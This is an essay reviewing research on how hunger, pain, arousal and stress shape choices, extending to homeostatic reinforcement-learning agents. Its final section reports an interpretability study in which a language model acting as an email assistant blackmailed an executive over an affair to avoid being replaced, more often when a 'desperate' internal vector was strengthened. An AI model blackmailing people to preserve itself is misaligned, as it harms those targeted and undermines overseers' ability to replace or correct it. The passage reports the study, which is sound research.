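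Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel followed the same patients, who were waiting for a kidney transplant, instead of comparing different people. Patients who received a kidney reported a lower quality of life a year later than they had predicted, and those who did not receive one reported a higher quality of life than they had predicted. But a patient's idea of what a rating of 0.5 means may shift over a year on a waiting list.

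### Anaesthesia during labour

Christensen-Szalanski's study of childbirth is valuable because it recorded the same women's preferences before and during labour. Most of those who had planned to do without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour. None did so earlier, which Loewenstein takes as evidence that impatience was not the cause.

His argument works well against the impatience Ainslie describes, in which a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Suppose relief from pain is worth 6 to a woman, and avoiding anaesthesia gives her a benefit worth 20 a month later. Forty days before labour, the relief is worth 6/41 = 0.15 and the benefit 20/71 = 0.28, so she plans to refuse. About 12 days before labour the two are equal, and after that she should want the anaesthetic. If the benefit were worth 60, she would switch about two days before. Women value these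 things differently, so on this account at least some should have changed their minds during the last weeks of pregnancy.

The argument doesn't work against the other formula for present bias, in which only the present moment gets extra weight. Suppose a woman counts everything after the present at half its value, and that pain relief is worth 6 to her and the later benefit of refusing it is worth 10. During pregnancy both lie in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to refuse. When labour starts, the relief is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and asks for the anaesthetic. The formula therefore predicts the timing that Loewenstein treated as evidence. A woman also doesn't know which day labour will start, which makes it harder to say when gradual impatience should have changed her mind.

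One could separate the two explanations by asking a woman in labour to decide now whether to have pain relief in an hour. If she is impatient, she should decline, because the relief is again in the future. If the pain has changed what she wants, or made future pain easier to imagine, she should accept.

The small sample also weakens the claim that nobody switched early, because small studies often miss changes that do occur. If one woman in ten would normally change her mind before labour, a study of 20 women would include no such woman about 12% of the time. The evidence for the reversal during labour is stronger, because most of the women who had planned to refuse changed their minds. The reversal also agrees with the experiment in which people who were not in pain accepted ice water for less money.

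In 1990 Slevin and colleagues found that cancer patients were much more willing than people without cancer, including doctors and nurses, to accept harsh chemotherapy for a small chance of benefit. Healthy people may fail to imagine how much they would want to live, or how tolerable a life limited by illness would come to seem. But fear may have led patients to accept treatment they would regret. The two groups also had different information, and patients who had already agreed to chemotherapy had a reason to convince themselves it was worthwhile. The study shows that healthy relatives and doctors are poor guides to what a patient will want, but not who is right about the treatment.

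### Whose preference a doctor should follow

A woman might tell her midwife in March that she doesn't want an anaesthetic, whatever she may say later, and then ask for one in May. The midwife can't follow both requests.

One reason to follow the woman's request in May is that she now knows what the pain is like, whereas in March she was forecasting it. Under projection bias, a person correctly values the part of an outcome that she will experience in the same state she is in when she decides. Her plan may also have been partly a hope. A midwife who overruled her would have to leave a conscious adult in severe pain that she is asking to have relieved, which needs a much better justification than a conversation two months earlier.

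The argument for following the woman's wishes from March is that she had time to think. She could weigh the risks, talk to her friends and consider how she would feel about the birth for years afterwards, whereas someone in severe pain finds it hard to think about anything except ending it. She may also have foreseen that she would change her mind. If a woman who has already had one child says that she will beg for the anaesthetic and wants the midwife to refuse, it is hard to argue that she doesn't understand what labour is like. A doctor who always follows the latest request prevents patients from committing themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

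Ulysses's case was easy, however, because he would have died if the crew had obeyed him. The harm that a change of mind could do matters a great deal. If an anaesthetic carries little risk for a particular woman, following her request in May will at worst leave her somewhat disappointed, while following her plan could mean hours of pain that she did not want. A recovering addict who told his doctor never to prescribe an opioid, and then asks for one in withdrawal, stands to lose much more if the doctor agrees. It is therefore reasonable to give his earlier instruction more weight, even if his craving is as intense as her pain.

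Each state also seems to be a better guide to some parts of the decision. A woman in labour knows best how much it hurts, but her calmer self may be a better judge of how she will feel afterwards. This suggests using both judgments, which doctors can partly arrange in advance. When a woman makes her plan, the midwife can ask her what she wants to happen if she changes her mind during labour, and how sure she would have to be. Her answer is still a forecast, but it covers the decision the midwife may face.

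The plan would better represent her own choice if labour pain made her disregard everything except relief, but nobody has shown that it does. Even if it did, the suffering would still be real, and her earlier self in March would not have to endure it.

Illnesses that people adapt to raise a different difficulty, because the later self isn't in a hot state. A healthy man might write that he never wants dialysis. If he later says that he is content on it, the doctor should continue, since his own report is better evidence about his life than his old guess. If he can no longer speak, the document is the clearest statement of his wishes, but the evidence on adaptation suggests that such documents are often too pessimistic. Still, he may not have been predicting his mood. He may have thought that depending on a machine was beneath him, and he might have seen getting used to it as part of what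 was wrong with it. A doctor who sets the document aside because patients are happier than healthy people expect may therefore not be addressing his objection.

Doctors have empathy gaps too. In a 2005 article on medical decisions, Loewenstein argued that health workers who aren't in pain may undertreat patients who are, because they underestimate how much the pain matters to the patient. This weakens the usual assumption behind informed consent, that a calm professional has done enough by explaining the facts clearly. Both the professional and the calm patient who signs the form can describe the pain accurately without appreciating it. It would help to tell patients what others chose once they were in pain, because they can use that information without having to imagine the feeling. For example, a midwife could tell a woman before labour that most of the women in one study who planned to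 refuse an anaesthetic changed their minds, and then ask her again what she wants.

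## What a state changes inside a choice: attention, spillover and consistency

A woman in labour who asks for an anaesthetic may be weighing the same considerations as before but giving more weight to pain, or she may have stopped weighing them, and her request alone doesn't show which. Researchers can learn more in a laboratory by recording what people look at while they decide and how long they take, checking whether the state affects choices unrelated to relieving it, and testing whether choices made in a hot state are consistent with each other.

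### What hungry people look at

*Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* (March and Gluth, 2024) tested 70 people in Hamburg twice, five to ten days apart, each time after an overnight fast. On one visit they drank a protein shake containing a quarter of their daily calorie needs, and on the other they had nothing. Each time they rated 66 foods for taste and health, then made 190 choices between two foods while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The screen showed a picture of each food and its Nutri-Score, a label that grades nutritional quality from A to E. At the end of each visit they received a food they had chosen.

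The main analysis covers the choices in which one food was tastier and the other healthier, about 76 per person. Participants usually took the tastier food, but less often when sated. In a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a choice, the coefficient for being sated was −0.211 (p = 0.04). For someone who looked at the tastier food for an average share of the time, that means choosing it in about 67% of cases when hungry and 63% when sated.

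That is a small effect with a borderline p-value, though hunger had a much stronger effect on whether people picked the food with more calories. One reviewer suggested that hungry people simply want more energy, and March and Gluth agreed that their data fit this too. Participants tended to rate higher-calorie foods as less healthy (a correlation of −0.73), so the experiment can hardly separate neglecting health from wanting calories, which is reasonable after an overnight fast. Participants also knew whether they had just drunk a meal, and in another study that March and Gluth cite, labelling plain water as increasing or reducing hunger changed how hungry people felt.

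Hunger also affected where people looked. In both states they looked at the pictures much more than at the Nutri-Scores, and the difference was slightly larger when they were hungry. When hungry, they also spent about one percentage point more of their viewing time on the tastier food. People are more likely to choose a food the longer they look at it, so March and Gluth estimated how much of hunger's effect on choice went through gaze. The total effect was 0.27 on the regression scale, of which 0.08 went through gaze and 0.19 did not.

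Gaze accounted for only about 30% of the effect. Even that figure assumes that looking causes choosing, when people may also look longer at a food because they are leaning towards it. March and Gluth stress that the remaining 0.19 was no longer statistically significant, but its 95% interval (−0.02 to 0.41) barely includes zero, and the −0.211 in the main regression was already estimated with gaze held constant.

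### Adding up the evidence

March and Gluth used drift diffusion models to explain both the choices and how long they took. These models assume that a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one food over the other. The total drifts towards the food the person values more, but it also varies randomly, and the person chooses when it reaches the threshold for either food. The drift is faster when the difference in value is larger, so choices between foods of similar value are slower and more error-prone.

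In the version that fitted best, the drift depends on where she is looking. Let ΔT be how much tastier the first food is and ΔH how much healthier it is. Leaving out a further discount on whichever food she isn't looking at, which hunger did not change, the drift is proportional to:

- ωΔT + (1 − ω)φ_H ΔH while she looks at the pictures
- ωφ_T ΔT + (1 − ω)ΔH while she looks at the Nutri-Scores

The weight ω is taste's share in her decision. The two φ's measure how much a piece of information still counts while she is looking at the other kind. If φ_H is 1, health counts fully while she looks at the pictures, and if it is 0, health counts only while she looks at the labels.

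March and Gluth estimate that ω was between 0.70 and 0.83 when people were sated and between 0.79 and 0.92 when they were hungry. Hunger also lowered φ_H but did not detectably change φ_T. Suppose a chocolate bar beats a cucumber by 3 points on taste and loses by 7 on health, and hunger raises ω from 0.76 to 0.86 and lowers φ_H from 0.6 to 0.3, while φ_T stays at 0.6. The three φ values are invented for the example. A positive number in the table means the total is moving towards the chocolate.

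| What she is looking at | Sated | Hungry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pictures | 1.27 | 2.29 |
| The Nutri-Scores | −0.31 | 0.57 |

When she is sated, looking at the labels moves her towards the cucumber, so how she divides her gaze can decide what she eats. When she is hungry, she moves towards the chocolate whatever she looks at. Most of the change in the first row comes from the higher weight on taste, which alone would raise 1.27 to 1.99, and the rest comes from the lower φ_H.

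This suggests that hunger changes a few quantities within a single valuation process, in which taste and health still contribute to the same total. Hungry people took about as long to decide and their thresholds didn't change, so hunger didn't make them hasty. They also didn't start closer to the tasty threshold, as they might have if hunger had primed them to choose the tasty food before weighing anything. The result also matches Fisher's finding that hunger raised students' bids for taste but hardly for health.

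But the weighted sum ωT + (1 − ω)H has the same form as Pennesi's blend of a hot self and a cold self, so someone who believes in drives can read ω as the share of control held by a drive for tasty food, which rises with hunger. All eight models that March and Gluth compared had a single running total, so the winning model was never tested against one with two competing processes. They planned to test whether taste enters the decision earlier than health, as one might expect of a fast, impulsive process, but they found little sign of it and could not estimate the timing reliably. The two accounts make different predictions about how people forecast their own choices and whether they pay to restrict their options, and nobody in the experiment did either.

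It is also uncertain how far hunger draws attention to food in general. In *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues*, Neal, Pepper and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat a 2010 experiment in which hungry students were more easily distracted by pictures of food. Participants watched 17 images flash past at ten a second and looked for a landscape turned on its side, which people can miss if a picture of food appears shortly before it. The researchers ran the task once online and once in person, with 29 and 28 people in the analyses, each tested after at least six hours without food and again after lunch. Hunger did not make the food pictures more distracting in either experiment.

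March and Gluth cite a 2021 meta-analysis as showing that hunger strengthens people's attention to food, while Neal and colleagues cite the same paper as concluding that the evidence doesn't support this. The two teams' own results are easier to reconcile. Neal and colleagues flashed pictures for a tenth of a second, which tests whether food grabs attention against a person's will, while March and Gluth's participants were looking for information they needed for a choice. A hungry person who cares more about taste has a reason to study the pictures longer, even if food doesn't capture her attention any more than usual.

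### Does hunger make people impatient about money?

Loewenstein's tighter formula implies that hunger makes people impatient about money only if they can spend it on food. That condition makes the prediction hard to test with money alone, so Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, also offered song downloads, which nobody can eat. They tested 50 people in Dundee twice, once within two hours of eating and once after ten hours without food. Each time, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, with the larger reward being £20, 20 song downloads or 10 chocolate bars. The table gives the median delay at which a reward lost half its value.

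| Reward | After eating | After fasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate bars | 35 days | 3 days |
| Money | 90 days | 40 days |
| Song downloads | 40 days | 12 days |

Skrynka and Vincent compared six hypotheses about how hunger affects choices about delayed rewards. These included no effect, an effect only on choices about food, an effect on choices about food and money, and an equal effect on all choices. The data clearly favoured a large effect on food with a smaller spillover to everything else. Skrynka and Vincent put the spillover at about 25% of the effect on food, measured in logarithms of the discount rate. The medians in the table imply a larger spillover, about a third for money and nearly half for songs, so the 25% figure is rough.

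The result for songs is the important one because people can't exchange a downloaded song for lunch. Impatience for money alone might only have reflected a wish to buy food, much as Giordano's patients may have wanted money for heroin. Skrynka and Vincent suggest that hungry people may seek other pleasures to make up for feeling bad. If so, a song now does relieve hunger a little, and Loewenstein's formula could still hold. But if any pleasant thing can count as relief, the formula rules out almost nothing.

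Food is more useful to people while they are hungry, as heroin is during withdrawal, and this can explain the larger effect on food without any special impatience for it. It doesn't explain the extra impatience for songs. A general increase in impatience, like the one in Pennesi's model, combined with the greater usefulness of food, would produce the whole pattern.

All these choices were imaginary, and participants knew whether they had fasted. The wider evidence is mixed. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviewed 23 studies in which people or animals went without food, sleep or drugs, and found that the effects on impatience varied. *Hunger and socioeconomic background additively predict impulsivity in humans* (2019) found that hunger predicted more impatient choices across three pooled studies, though not in every study on its own. Skrynka and Vincent also cite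 several experiments in which smokers deprived of nicotine became more impatient for cigarettes but not for money. Stress hormones may affect choices about money, as pain seems to. Riis Vestergaard and colleagues (2018) concluded from a study of cortisol that the immediate physical effects of stress may raise impatience but the delayed ones do not.

The largest summary, *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (Orquin and Kurzban, 2016), combined 42 studies of blood sugar rather than hunger. Low blood sugar made people more impatient about food and, to a lesser extent, about money, the same order as in the Dundee study. It also made them more willing to pay and work for food and less willing to pay and work for other things. The drive for food could be taking effort away from every other goal, or people could be budgeting sensibly, because someone who means to spend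 more on food has less left over.

Low blood sugar also led people to rely more on intuition and less on deliberation, but only in decisions unrelated to food. If hunger triggered an impulsive system for getting food, we would expect deliberation to suffer most in decisions about food. However, blood sugar is an imperfect measure of hunger, and Vadillo et al. (2016) judged the evidence from related studies claiming that glucose fuels self-control to be weak.

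A study described in the Psychonomic Society's *Grab a Snickers* comes closer to showing separate processes. People played a game for imaginary alien money, and the researchers estimated how much they planned ahead and how much they repeated whatever had paid off before. Hungry people relied more on repetition and won more, while their planning did not change significantly. So hunger seems to have strengthened only one of the two ways of choosing, in a task that did not involve food. These were not separate drives, though, because both pursued the same reward and differed only in how they learned to get it.

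### Risk and sexual arousal

Biologists have a reason to expect hunger to change attitudes to risk. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. It would starve in a patch that always yields 8, so it does better in one with the same average that yields 4 or 12 with equal chance. If it needs only 6, it should choose the reliable patch. This is the energy budget rule. A single utility function can express it, since hunger only changes how the value of food varies with the amount.

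In *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist think this rule best explains their results. Low blood sugar made people more willing to gamble over how much food they would get, but not more willing to eat food that might harm them. On average it did not change how much risk they took over other rewards, though results varied between studies. Loewenstein's idea that hunger affects only choices about food fits these results on risk better than it fits those on patience.

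In 2006 Ditto and colleagues reported that people who could smell freshly baked cookies paid less attention to the odds when they gambled, and took more risks when they were likely to lose. Others often cited this as evidence that hunger makes people reckless. *An appetite for risk?* (2018) describes two attempts to reproduce the extra risk-taking, one with food at stake and one with money, and the smell had no overall effect in either. When people gambled for money, smelling cookies and going several hours without eating had different effects, so researchers can't assume that one can stand in for the other.

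Sexual arousal gives a sharper test of spillover, because in three experiments cited in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (Jahedi, Deck and Ariely, 2016), men became much more impatient for money after looking at erotic pictures. Jahedi and his colleagues then tested 144 men at Duke University. Each man completed 80 short tasks and saw a picture before each one. The pictures showed everyday objects for 53 men and were sexually explicit for 91. At the end, the researchers picked one task at random and paid him real money for it.

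| Task | Everyday pictures | Explicit pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the larger sum, usually a week later | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Chose the gamble or sure sum with the higher average, for gains | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| The same, for losses | 48.1% | 48.4% |
| Chose the healthier snack, to receive in a week | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Got a multiplication right | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Estimated a number well after seeing a misleading one | 44.0% | 38.6% |

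The men's patience did not change. They had to return a week later anyway, so they had little reason to doubt that a delayed payment would arrive. They took more risks over gains (p = 0.058) and estimated numbers less well (p = 0.046), but the researchers ran seven tests, including an addition task that almost everyone got right. With seven independent tests, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is about 30%, even if the pictures had no effect.

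The pictures may have been too mild. Men who saw the explicit ones rated their arousal during the study at 2.7 out of 5 on average, probably below the level Ariely and Loewenstein required, while the others averaged 1.1. But the three earlier experiments also used pictures or similar cues and found large effects. Jahedi and colleagues point out that most research on arousal has used small samples and imaginary stakes. Their study is the better evidence on patience, at least for arousal of this strength.

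They also compare arousal with mental load. In an earlier study by Deck and Jahedi, people who had to remember long numbers while deciding became more impatient and took fewer risks. If an emotional system and a reasoning system shared control, with one gaining whatever the other lost, exciting the first should have the same effect as burdening the second. But arousal seemed to increase risk-taking. This result is too weak to refute the shared-control model, but it doesn't support it.

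Brain scans don't show a clean division between emotion and cognition either. Jahedi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which sexual arousal was accompanied by activity in the amygdala, which they class as emotional, and in the parietal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex, which they class as cognitive. The insula appears on both lists. March and Gluth cite a scanning study by Hutcherson and Tusche in which reminders about health strengthened value signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal region often linked to self-control, when the reminders conflicted with a tasty choice. This could be a separate reasoning system resisting the tasty choice, but it could also be a single valuation that now gives health more weight, since that change would have to show up somewhere in the brain too. Several regions can contribute to one valuation, so finding them active doesn't show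 how many goals there are.

### Do hot choices fit together?

A drunk or frightened person might choose in a way that no utility function could describe. Economists can check this with a counterpart of the small-menu test. They have people spend a budget at different prices and see whether the choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

Suppose a woman has $12 to spend on apples and snacks on each of two shopping trips. On the first, apples cost $1 and snacks $2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 snacks. On the second, the prices are reversed, and she buys 5 apples and 2 snacks. The second basket would have cost only $9 on the first trip, so she must have liked the first basket better. But the first basket would also have cost only $9 on the second trip, so she must have liked the second basket better. If she prefers more food to less, no single utility function can explain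 both purchases.

A person reveals that she prefers basket A to basket B if she buys A when B costs no more. These comparisons can form a chain, from A to B to C. GARP requires that no chain starting from A end at a basket she bought when A was strictly cheaper. Some utility function in which more is better fits all her choices if and only if they obey this rule. In the example, the contradiction would disappear if she had been hungry on the first occasion and sated on the second, because u(c, s) allows a different ranking in each state. The test is therefore informative only about choices made in the same state.

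Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, ran the test on customers at a bar and measured their blood alcohol. People well above the legal driving limit obeyed GARP about as often as sober people. They also did as well on the independence axiom, a stricter rule for gambles. Under that rule, someone who prefers an apple to a snack should also prefer a 50% chance of the apple to a 50% chance of the snack.

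In a further experiment, however, attitudes to risk varied with drinking among women but not men. Women who had drunk little were more cautious than men, while those who had drunk more were more tolerant of risk. So alcohol may have changed what some people wanted without making their choices incoherent, as one would expect from a state-dependent utility function. But the study was correlational, and women who drink a lot in bars may have been bolder before they arrived.

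Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) cite studies in which people's choices also often obeyed GARP despite sleep deprivation, drugs, acute stress or a demanding mental task. In one of these studies, *Cortisol meets GARP*, Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues stressed people by having them hold a hand in ice water. A dissertation from Düsseldorf, *A Stress-Test of Economic Rationality*, also concludes that acute stress need not make people less rational. But Lüpken and colleagues warn that people may be consistent in each state and still want different things in each, so preferences measured in calm people may not apply to stressed ones.

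The list leaves out hunger and sexual arousal, the two states with the best evidence of changed choices, and covers fear only to the extent that stress resembles it. Ice water does produce a strong visceral state, but people choose after taking their hand out, and the baskets of goods they choose between wouldn't relieve the cold. A stricter test would let hungry people spend a budget on food they could eat at once.

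Passing the test is also easier than it sounds. Suppose the woman with $12 chose at random, with every affordable split equally likely. She would contradict herself only if she bought fewer than 4 apples when apples were cheap and fewer than 4 snacks when snacks were cheap. Each has a one-in-three chance, so she would pass eight times out of nine. With more budgets, random choices fail far more often, but the test can still miss small lapses in a few choices. A finding that drunk and sober people pass at similar rates is convincing only if the test could have caught people who were choosing badly.

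A perfect score for consistency would not rule out most theories of drives, because a person governed by one drive, or by a fixed blend of two, would also choose consistently. Their choices would be inconsistent if control passed from one drive to another depending on what was on offer, for instance if the sight of a snack triggered an appetite that an apple did not. The tests on drinkers and stressed people make such switching less likely for those states. Switching is most plausible when a hungry person can see and smell food, but the evidence for that case is still missing.

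## Internal-state variables in artificial agents

Programmers know whether they gave an artificial agent one value function or several, whereas nobody can directly count the drives in a hungry person. They can also set the agent's "hunger" to any level and run the same choice again, so they can check which kinds of behaviour each design produces.

Comparing an artificial agent to a hungry person makes sense only if the agent has a variable that works like hunger. The variable should last over several steps and change which of the agent's goals takes priority. It should be reversible, which rules out most learning, because training usually changes an agent permanently. It should also be separate from the description of the options, since a lower price makes cake more attractive without changing a person's appetite.

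A delivery robot's battery level qualifies if a low charge makes the robot look for a socket instead of delivering its parcel, and it goes back to delivering once it has recharged. None of these conditions requires feeling, but Loewenstein's visceral states feel good or bad by definition. A machine could therefore meet all the conditions without having a visceral state in his sense.

### Reward as relief

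In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones to repeat. The designer usually fixes the reward in advance, so a glass of water is worth as much to an agent that has just drunk ten as to one that has drunk none. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, make the reward depend on the agent's body instead. The body has several levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as water and glucose, and each has an ideal level, or set point, h*. The drive D is the distance of the whole body from its set points:

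D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome K changes the levels from H to H + K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin use "drive" to mean a single number that combines all needs, so their agent has one value function and no separate drives in the sense used so far.

If n is 4 and m is 2, an agent short of 3 units of food and 2 of water has a drive of √(3⁴ + 2⁴) = 9.85. Eating one unit lowers this to √(2⁴ + 2⁴) = 5.66, a reward of 4.19. Drinking one unit lowers it only to √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = 9.06, a reward of 0.79, so the agent eats. The table shows what happens at other levels.

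| Short of food by | Short of water by | Reward for eating one unit | Reward for drinking one unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.79 | 4.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.12 |

The same formula produced every number in the table, though someone watching the agent switch from food to water as it grew thirstier might conclude that a thirst drive had taken over from a hunger drive.

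Thirst also lowers the value of food. An agent that is short of 2 units of food gets a reward of 3.00 for eating if it isn't thirsty and 0.79 if it is very thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals and why a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. The effect fits even Loewenstein's more restrictive formula, in which each good has only one state of its own, although it might look like one drive suppressing the others. The fourth powers correspond to his v's, and the square root is the outer function that combines them.

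The rule also makes the agent cautious. If it is short of 2 units of food and nothing else, one unit for certain is worth 3. Two units are worth 4, so an even chance of two units or none is worth only 2. Under the energy budget rule, by contrast, a starving bird should take the gamble. The formula has no point at which the agent dies, so it can't represent the bird's problem.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its total reward under this rule also minimises its total distance from the set points, if it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. If the drive goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and down to 1, the rewards are 2, −1 and 3, which add up to 4, the same as going straight from 5 to 1. An agent that didn't discount would therefore have no reason to avoid a long period of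 starvation if its drive ended at the same level.

Agents rewarded for staying near an ideal internal state can learn to deal with a need before it arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for staying near its ideal temperature learned to do the same.

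The agent had learned which action worked after the cue, so it didn't have to imagine being cold. A smoker can likewise learn to stay away from parties without feeling the craving beforehand. In their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) add that such an agent may let one need get worse for a while if this reduces its total need later, as when a body with an infection runs a fever. So putting up with a present need for a later benefit doesn't require a second system either.

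### A separate learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built the alternative and compared the two in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places. Each agent had four needs that grew steadily and could see only the squares around it. One kind of agent had a single neural network that learned from the combined reward, with the same exponents as in the example above. The other had four smaller networks, one per need, and each learned only from the relief of its own need. This agent added up the four networks' value estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Both kinds had about a million adjustable parameters.

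The agents with four learners reached the set points for their needs sooner and stayed closer to them than agents with one learner. Agents with one learner did better the longer they spent moving at random at the start, while those with four did as well or better with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the food learner determines where the agent goes, the other learners gain experience of places they would not have led it to, without the need for random moves.

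From halfway through training, the researchers also held one need at 20, far above its set point of 5. The agents with four learners kept managing the other three needs. The agents with one learner managed them much worse and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain much of the apparent advantage of separate drives. A need stuck 15 units from its set point contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Correcting a 1-unit shortage in another need then earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, when it would earn 1 if every other need were satisfied. The stuck need almost wiped out the reward for meeting the others, just as thirst lowered the value of food, while each of the separate learners still earned its full reward. The experiment changed the reward as well as the number of learners, so a single learner whose reward added up the four separate drives might have coped much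 better.

The same team's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), found these advantages in a variety of environments. Agents with separate learners also coped better as the number of needs grew. The team suggests that this may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. The simulations show that separate drives can be useful but can't establish that people have them, since evolution may have solved the problem another way.

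### The six tests on an agent with four learners

The agent with four learners is a good subject for the six tests in the earlier table because we already know it has competing drives. Dulberg and colleagues didn't run these tests, but we can infer most of the results from their design.

| Test | Agent with a learner for each need |
| --- | --- |
| Does it forecast its choices in another state accurately? | Not always, because each learner's estimates assume that it will control every later move |
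| Does feedback reduce the error? | Not this error, which is part of the training rule |
| Does it pay for commitment despite an accurate forecast? | No |
| Does it pay to undo that commitment once hot? | It has none to undo |
| Are its choices consistent within a state? | Yes, because it ranks the moves by a single total |
| Does the state affect choices about unrelated goods? | Little, because thirst doesn't reduce the food learner's reward |

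The forecasting error comes from the standard training method. Each network estimates a place's value from the next move it rates highest, even if the networks' combined ratings favor another move. Suppose the agent can go either to a fork, where it must choose between food worth 10 and water worth 10, or to a place that offers both food worth 8 and water worth 8. The food network values the fork at 10, and so does the water network, for a total of 20. The other place totals only 16, so the agent goes to the fork and gets 10 instead of 16.

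This error makes the agent overvalue having options, so it would never pay to remove one. The error doesn't depend on the agent's present state, so it isn't projection bias. Removing an option can't improve the best move left to any of the four learners, so it can't raise their total. The earlier table listed payments for commitment as a prediction of competing drives, but that prediction holds only if some part of the agent foresees that another part will take control. The cold mode of Bernheim and Rangel's drug user foresees this, but none of the four learners does. A refusal to pay for commitment is therefore weak evidence against separate drives.

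### Relieving the need without doing the task

People can relieve some needs without doing what those needs evolved to make them do, for example by taking drugs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a similar shortcut in some runs, a button that reset all their needs to zero. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They got rewards for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's overall drive was the sum of the squared needs, which was 0.75 at the start.

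Without the button, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but with it only 2 of 80 did, even though agents could always earn more by reaching the goal. Relieving the needs earns at most 0.75 per episode, however often the agent presses. On the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent that pressed once or twice and also reached the goal earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

The agents had one reward function, which gave much more reward for reaching the goal than for pressing the button all day. Their moves were close to random, and in half of the settings they pressed the button less often than chance. This does not fit the idea that a drive for relief had taken control. Metoyer interprets it as a failure to learn the task, presumably because easy relief left the agents with little to learn from.

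Some agents without the button fell into a different trap, repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. None of the 40 agents at the two slowest rates of need growth did this, but 18 of 20 did when the needs grew by a thirtieth at each step. When the needs grew faster still, such agents kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and their total reward from relief was negative. This is about as close as a simple agent comes to an addict on a binge who neglects everything else, and it too came from a single reward function and bad learning.

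A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3. Because the designer imposed the penalty, this doesn't test whether an agent would choose to restrict itself. In a smaller version of the task, Metoyer calculated that having the button was worth between 0.01 and 0.05 to a perfect planner. Such a planner would never give up reward to remove it, yet real learners did far better without it. This suggests that restricting an agent's options can help even when it has no conflict between drives and no present bias, if the option interferes with learning.

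Other recent work builds on the idea of bodily variables but does not settle how many drives an agent should have. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using an estimate of the agent's internal condition both as its reward and to control how it adapts. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) have bodies that become harder to maintain as they deteriorate. In one condition, an agent also receives its partner's internal levels as an input, so unlike a person, it does not need to judge its partner's hunger by its own.

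### Emotion concepts in a language model

Language models such as Claude have no body to keep near a set point. They learn to predict text, and developers then train them to act as an assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something that works like an emotion. They had the model write short stories about a character feeling one of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They subtracted the average activity across all emotions from the average for "desperate" stories to get a "desperate" vector, a direction in the model's activity that they could measure or strengthen in other settings.

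The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user wrote that he had taken Tylenol and his pain was gone, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg. Earlier text also had a lasting effect. When a user described an anniversary party, the "happy" vector was less active during the description if he had first said that his marriage had been hard lately than if he had said that things were good, though the description was identical.

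To test whether the vectors affected preferences, the researchers had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

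These effects are large, but they aren't a good analogue of a state like hunger, because the researchers strengthened the vector only while the model was processing the words for some of the activities. This is more like making some dishes look better on the menu than like making the diner hungry.

A second experiment comes closer. The model acted as an email assistant at a company and learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. When the researchers did not alter its vectors, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Blackmail became substantially more common when they strengthened the "desperate" vector throughout the task, and much rarer when they strengthened the "calm" vector. When they strongly suppressed "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as leverage.

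The variable changed which consideration decided the model's choice, even though the text stayed the same. It also varied within a run. In one transcript, the "desperate" vector was low while the model read routine emails, rose when the model worked out that it had seven minutes left, and fell when it later answered a friendly message.

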